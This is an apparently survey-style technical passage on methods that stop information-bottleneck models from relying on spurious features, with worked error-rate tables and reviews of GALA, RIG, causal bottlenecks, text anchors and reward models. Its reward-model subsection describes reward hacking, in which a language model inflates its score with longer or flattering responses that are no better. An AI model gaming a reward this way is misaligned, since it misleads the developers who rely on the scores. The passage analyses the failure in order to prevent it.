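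## Remedies and the extra information each one needs

Two problems can have identical pooled training data but different causal features, so a method that uses only those data will be wrong in at least one of them. Any remedy therefore needs information beyond the pooled data.

### Two problems with the same training data

Chen and colleagues base their theory on what they call two-piece graphs, which are essentially the running example with graph pieces in place of digit class and colour.

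Their Proposition 3.4 formalises this swap argument, and its proof works for any pair of error rates. The next table applies it to the coloured digits, with two equally common training environments.

| Problem | Digit class is wrong in | Colour is wrong in | Causal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 25% and 25% | 10% and 20% | Digit class |
| Swapped problem | 20% and 30% | 15% and 15% | Colour |

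In both problems, the digit class is wrong in 25% of the pooled data and the colour is wrong in 15%, and the two errors are independent given the label. Each combination of class, colour and label therefore has the same probability in one problem as in the other. At β = 8, the bottleneck keeps only the colour in both problems, which is a mistake in the running example but correct in the swapped one.

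Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions as the minimum for learning the causal part without environment labels:

- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious part, there are two training environments in which its relation to the label differs, while the causal part's relation stays the same.
- Variation consistency: H(C|Y) and H(S|Y) differ in every training environment. The explanation in the paper asks for slightly more, namely that the same part has the stronger link to the label in each environment.

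Both problems in the table meet these two assumptions, since colour is the stronger feature in every environment and the spurious feature varies. The assumptions may be necessary, but they are not sufficient.

Some graph methods try to create the missing environments. They divide each graph into an estimated causal part and an estimated spurious part, then combine parts from different graphs and keep the label of the estimated causal part. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when a method mistakes the spurious part for the causal one, using the same error rates as the running example. In the new data, the spurious feature S still has a 15% error rate, but the true causal feature is wrong 50% of the time, so only S helps predict the label.

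### Asking for labels on altered examples

The counterfactual supervision of Deng and Jia adds labels for inputs that never occurred in training. It works with linear encoders and proceeds as follows:

1. Train an encoder with IB-ERM.
2. Separate the directions of the input that the encoder uses from those it ignores.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set the used directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave everything else as it was.
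4. Ask a person to label both copies.
5. If the two labels match, delete the used directions from the data and return to step 1. If they differ, keep the encoder.

Suppose the first encoder has picked up the colour of the ground. The two copies then show the same cow on very green and on very sandy ground. The annotator answers "cow" both times, so the ground colour cannot determine the label, and the next round has to work without it. In the swapped problem, changing the colour would change the answer. Proposition 3.4 does not apply to the method because the two problems have the same training data, but the annotator's answers distinguish them.

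Deng and Jia proved that the method finds a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error in all three of their causal diagrams, including the one in which the label causes S. If S causes C, they also assume that a linear boundary on S separates the training labels. The proof requires only one training environment, and in their Example 2 the method had zero error with just one.

The theorem sets the risk threshold r equal to the label noise q, so the user has to know how noisy the labels are. In the running example, q is 25%. With a stricter threshold of 15%, the first round could still find the colour and the annotator could still reject it, but no remaining feature would be accurate enough to qualify.

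The procedure has a more serious weakness when the first encoder mixes C and S. Changing the directions the encoder uses then changes the animal as well as the ground, so the two labels differ and the procedure stops with S still in the encoder. This probably happened in Deng and Jia's Example 1, the cow-and-camel problem in which the background always matches. With three environments, counterfactual supervision had an error of 0.22, the same as IB-ERM. Deng and Jia say this is because the first round extracted the causal features, but an encoder that used only those features would have had an error near zero.

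The answers must also be reliable. If they were as noisy as the labels in the running example, two copies with the same true label would receive the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Relying on a single question would then often mean keeping a spurious feature, although asking several people would help. An annotator can read a coloured digit, but if an X-ray's label comes from a biopsy, nobody can label an altered copy because there is no patient to biopsy.

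Each round also requires extra supervision. Because the theory covers only linear models, Deng and Jia suggest extending the method to photographs by first learning a representation in which causal and spurious features are linearly separate, though learning such a representation is itself hard.

### Using an assistant model's mistakes

GALA, a method from Chen and colleagues, requires no extra labels. It first trains an assistant model in the ordinary way, assuming that the model will rely on S. The assistant's mistakes then identify the examples in which S points to the wrong label, and GALA uses those examples in place of a second environment.

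The main model extracts part of each graph and classifies the graph from it. During training, GALA pulls together the representations of graphs that have the same label but different assistant predictions, and pushes apart those with different labels but the same assistant prediction. In the running example, an assistant that follows colour is wrong for 15% of the pooled images. Two images that GALA pulls together always differ in colour but have the same digit class 62.5% of the time, and two images that it pushes apart always have the same colour. Colour therefore doesn't help with either task, but digit class does.

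The method was designed for graphs, and Chen and colleagues tested it on two-piece graphs with three classes. The next table gives test accuracy in percent, and its first column lists the strengths of the causal and spurious parts. XGNN is ordinary training with a network that extracts part of the graph, GSAT applies an information bottleneck to that extraction, and CIGA looks for the part that graphs with the same label share.

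| Strength of C, S | Ordinary training | XGNN | GSAT | IB-IRM | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 75.7 | 83.1 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 42.7 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

All the methods do reasonably well when C is stronger, and all but GALA lose at least 25 points when S becomes stronger. The bottleneck methods do not prevent this drop, but the table gives little reason to think they cause it. GSAT is less accurate than XGNN in every row, by 1.7 to 4.9 points, and the gap does not grow steadily as S gets stronger.

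On graphs made from the two-class coloured digits, GALA reached 68.9% accuracy, against 21.6% for ordinary training and 23.6% for IB-IRM. GALA's score is close to the 75% that a model would get by identifying the digit class perfectly. On six datasets about whether a molecule binds to a drug target, GALA beat ordinary training by only 0.8 to 3.8 points and stayed 7 to 20 points below an oracle. IB-IRM did worse than ordinary training on five of the six.

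These results seem to contradict Proposition 3.4, because GALA succeeds both when C is stronger and when S is stronger. If the assistant just followed the better predictor, GALA would always discard that predictor, so it would wrongly discard C when C is stronger. Chen and colleagues answer that ordinary training learns both features when C is stronger, so the assistant's mistakes no longer come from C alone. This doesn't help for two bits with independent errors, because the most accurate prediction still follows the stronger bit.

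The graphs must therefore provide some other clue. The pieces differ in shape and perhaps in how easily a network learns them. GALA's theorem also assumes that the size of the causal part is known and that the spurious parts in the two groups of examples are unrelated given the label. In effect, it assumes that the spurious part S determines how the assistant's mistakes separate the examples. Chen and colleagues list the sizes of the two parts as a factor that future work should study.

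GALA also needs the assistant to make mistakes. If S is never wrong, an assistant that follows S makes none, so there is no second group. If S is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the assistant supplies one useful example per thousand. GALA can show these examples more often during training, but repeating them adds no variety.

### Rewarding shared information

Halder and colleagues start from GALA and add a term for redundant information, the information about the label that C and S both carry. Their method, redundancy-guided invariant graph learning (RIG), responds to a problem in an extended version of CIGA, which requires the estimated spurious part to carry no more information about the label than the estimated causal part. In the pooled running example, S carries 0.390 bits and C carries 0.189, so correctly separating C from S violates this requirement. It can be met only if the estimated causal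 part includes some of S.

RIG drops this rule and maximises

I(Y; estimated C) + redundant information in the two estimated parts,

subject to GALA's condition on the estimated causal part. After a warm-up with ordinary training, it alternates between two steps. In one, it freezes the division of the graph and estimates the redundancy by training two networks, one on each part, to produce the same output while that output predicts the label. In the other, it freezes those networks and improves the division and the classifier.

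Redundancy is symmetric, so it cannot show which part is causal. In the pooled running example it is 0.189 bits whichever way round the labels "causal" and "spurious" go:

| Estimated causal part | Information about the label | Redundancy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.378 |
| S | 0.390 | 0.189 | 0.579 |
| Both C and S | 0.489 | 0 | 0.489 |

The correct division has the lowest sum of the three, and the reversed division has the highest. Only GALA's condition can exclude the reversed division, so RIG depends on the assistant, as GALA does.

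The estimate also has a weakness, because it relies on a lower bound on redundancy. The bound is the most label information in any variable that can be computed exactly from each part alone. Two coins that sometimes disagree share no such variable except a constant, so in the running example the bound is zero although the redundancy is 0.189 bits. RIG penalizes disagreement instead of requiring exact agreement, so the estimate depends on the weight of the penalty.

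In Halder and colleagues' experiments, RIG scored slightly higher than GALA on the two-piece graphs with a strong S (77.8% against 76.5%, and 65.6% against 64.4%), but both differences are smaller than one standard deviation. On the coloured digits, both methods scored 69.0%. GALA's 64.4% is also eight points below the figure that Chen and colleagues reported for the same strengths, a far larger gap than the one between GALA and RIG. There is little evidence so far that the redundancy term itself helps against a dominant S.

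### Replacing prediction with the effect of an intervention

The bottleneck keeps S because S predicts the label. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, change what the representation has to preserve. Their objective is to

minimise I(X;Z) − β I_c(Y | do(Z)).

do(Z) means setting Z to a value instead of observing it. I_c is the average amount by which setting Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Setting Z means setting the input X to one of the values that Z stands for. All values of X start out equally likely unless the user chooses otherwise.

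In the running example, the label causes the colour, so repainting a digit has no effect on its label. I_c is therefore zero for S, however well S predicts the label. Changing the digit class does affect the label, and I_c for C is 0.189 bits. An encoder that keeps or drops whole features will then keep C alone whenever β exceeds 5.3. Making S more predictive no longer raises this threshold, which is the same as when S is pure noise.

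To calculate I_c, one has to know what interventions would do. An experiment can supply this directly. Otherwise, Simoes and colleagues assume that the data include a set of variables W that accounts for every common cause of X and Y (a backdoor set). The effect of setting X to x is then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(w) p(y | x, w), summed over the values w.

Adjusting for W compares cases with the same value of W and then averages over those values, which removes any link between X and Y that exists only because W affects both.

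The causal bottleneck was tested on three small artificial problems. In the first, the outcome depends on whether a number is odd or even, and the two have no common cause. The causal and standard bottlenecks are equivalent here, and both find the right answer. In the second, the outcome depends on the sum of two bits, and a third variable affects both the outcome and one of the bits. The causal bottleneck recovered the sum in 98% of runs. The standard bottleneck assigned different codes to the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), which have the same effect, and the same code to (0,0) and (0,1), which have different effects.

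The third problem concerns four mutations and the body mass of mice. Each of the first two mutations has a small effect, but together they have a much larger one. The third mutation partly protects against this combined effect, and the fourth has no effect. A mouse's strain affects both its body mass and how common the third and fourth mutations are. The representation had four possible values, as many as there are levels of causal effect.

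With these four values, the causal bottleneck found the right grouping in 95% of runs. The standard bottleneck missed the protective effect of the third mutation and used one of its values for mice that had the third and fourth mutations but neither of the first two. The third and fourth mutations together are highly informative about strain, and hence about body mass. In the reported setting, about 14% of mice are in this group, while only 9% have both of the first two mutations and could benefit from the third. Information about strain therefore improved prediction more than information about the protective effect.

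This directly demonstrates that a non-causal feature can displace causal information when capacity is limited. The number of values set the limit, as the comparison put no weight on compression. The standard bottleneck also weights inputs by their observed frequencies, while the causal one treats all interventions as equally likely. That difference probably made the rare double mutation easier to lose, but the fourth mutation would have had no predictive value without the influence of strain.

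The backdoor formula does not cover the running example because the label itself causes the colour, so no third variable can account for the link between them. Applying the formula would also require the causal diagram, which already shows that colour has no effect on the label. The method is more useful when a recorded variable, such as the strain of a mouse or the hospital that took a scan, explains the spurious link. If nobody recorded that variable, the formula gives the wrong effect.

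The mutation problem has only 16 possible inputs, yet Simoes and colleagues ran 12 optimisers for each setting to avoid poor local solutions. They leave continuous variables and larger problems to future work.

### Class names as anchors

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes its extra information from language. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For each class, CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cow" into a fixed anchor. An image encoder then learns to place every image near the anchor of its class. One term of the loss separates the classes, another pulls the images of each class close together, and a third aligns their average with the anchor.

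The reasoning is that an anchor made from words contains no grass, lighting or drawing style, so it cannot pass these on to the image encoder. Lyou and colleagues tested this idea on photographs and drawings from four sources and found that image encoders carried a lot of information about the source, while text encoders carried almost none.

With ResNet-50, a standard image network, the method reached 59.9% accuracy on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier method. On NICO++, a collection in which the background changes between training and test, it reached 95.7%, compared with 82.6%.

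Part of the gain does not come from language. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, the best earlier method scored 74.4%, random anchors 76.6% and text anchors 79.0%. Text mattered far more on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, where random anchors scored 36.4% and text anchors 58.3%. Lyou and colleagues caution that the large datasets used to pretrain image networks may contain images similar to the test data, though their method kept its lead on a network for which this is less likely.

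The theory does not cover a spurious feature that predicts the label, because it assumes that S is independent of both the causal feature and the text guidance. The guidance consists of one anchor per class, so it contains exactly the same information as the label. In the pooled running example, colour shares 0.390 bits with the label and therefore also with the anchors. If colour matched the label in every training image, an encoder could place each image exactly on its anchor using colour alone.

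The compression term does not change this. Lyou and colleagues penalise I(X;Z|Y), the information Z carries about the input once the label is known, with a weight b. Like the penalty on H(Z|Y), this penalty gives an ordinary bottleneck, here with β = 1 + 1/b. It removes information irrelevant to the training label, such as whether the image is a sketch or a photograph, and keeps the better predictor of the label. The benchmarks mostly test changes of style, place and background, and do not make the background a better predictor than the object.

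The method can also remove context needed for a correct answer. On OfficeHome, Lyou and colleagues compared it with VL2V, which also learns from CLIP's image encoder. Their method was right in 13.4% of cases where VL2V was wrong, and wrong in 7.1% where VL2V was right. Many of the errors in that second group involved objects that are hard to recognise in isolation, such as an oven that the model mistook for a printer.

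### Length and style in reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. The preference is the label, the quality of a response corresponds to C, and its length or a flattering tone can correspond to S. If the reward model relies on length, the language model can raise its score by writing longer responses that are no better, a failure known as reward hacking.

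One group of methods requires the developer to name the spurious attribute. ODIN, for example, has separate outputs for quality and length. Naming the attribute supplies exactly the information that the swap argument shows is needed, but only for attributes that someone has thought of.

InfoRM (2024, with a follow-up in 2025) uses a bottleneck instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that compresses its internal representation of the prompt and response with a variational bottleneck and keeps what helps to predict preferences. This should remove details that have no bearing on preferences. But if length predicts preferences better than quality does, the situation is the same as in the running example, and strong compression will favour length.

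The factored model of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, appeared in January 2026. It divides the representation into a causal part, which alone determines the score, and a non-causal part for everything else. Training combines four aims:

- The causal part should predict preferences.
- Both parts should be compressed, as in a variational bottleneck.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
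- The non-causal part should not predict preferences. A second predictor tries to do so, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

The last aim works against the method when S is predictive. Here, quality replaces C and length replaces S, with the error rates from the pooled running example. Training lowers the reward model's loss and raises the second predictor's loss. The next table gives both losses in bits, assuming the best possible predictors.

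| Causal part holds | Non-causal part holds | Loss of the reward model | Loss of the second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Length | 0.811 | 0.610 |
| Length | Quality | 0.610 | 0.811 |
| Both | Neither | 0.511 | 1.000 |

The correct division ranks last on both counts. Compression does not favour it over the reversed division, because each feature has one bit. A predictive length signal therefore tends to move into the part that determines the score. CausalRM separates what predicts preferences from what does not. This matches the division into causal and non-causal factors only if length adds nothing to the prediction.

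Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematical problems and open-ended dialogue, using language models of about seven billion parameters. They report that its reward models were more accurate than those from earlier methods and less sensitive to length and flattery, and that language models trained on their scores performed better. These results are compatible with the table if length was a weak predictor in the preference data.

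The study examined whether CausalRM predicts preferences more accurately, whether this leads to better language models, and whether the scores depend less on length and flattery. None of these questions concerns an attribute that predicts preferences better than quality does. A suitable test would hold fixed how reliably quality predicts preferences, vary how often people prefer the longer response in the training data, and then check the scores on pairs where the shorter response is better.

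### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Extra information needed | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual supervision | Labels for altered examples, and the level of label noise | Keeps S if the first encoder mixes it with C |
| GALA | An assistant whose mistakes come from S | Can discard C if C is the better predictor; has nothing to work with if S is never wrong |
| Redundancy-guided learning | The same as GALA | The same as GALA, because redundancy is symmetric |
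| Causal information bottleneck | Effects of interventions, or a record of all common causes | Gives wrong effects if a common cause is missing; untested on large inputs |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | Class names and a pretrained text encoder | Keeps S if S predicts the label |
| Factored reward model | None beyond the preference data | Moves a predictive S into the causal part |
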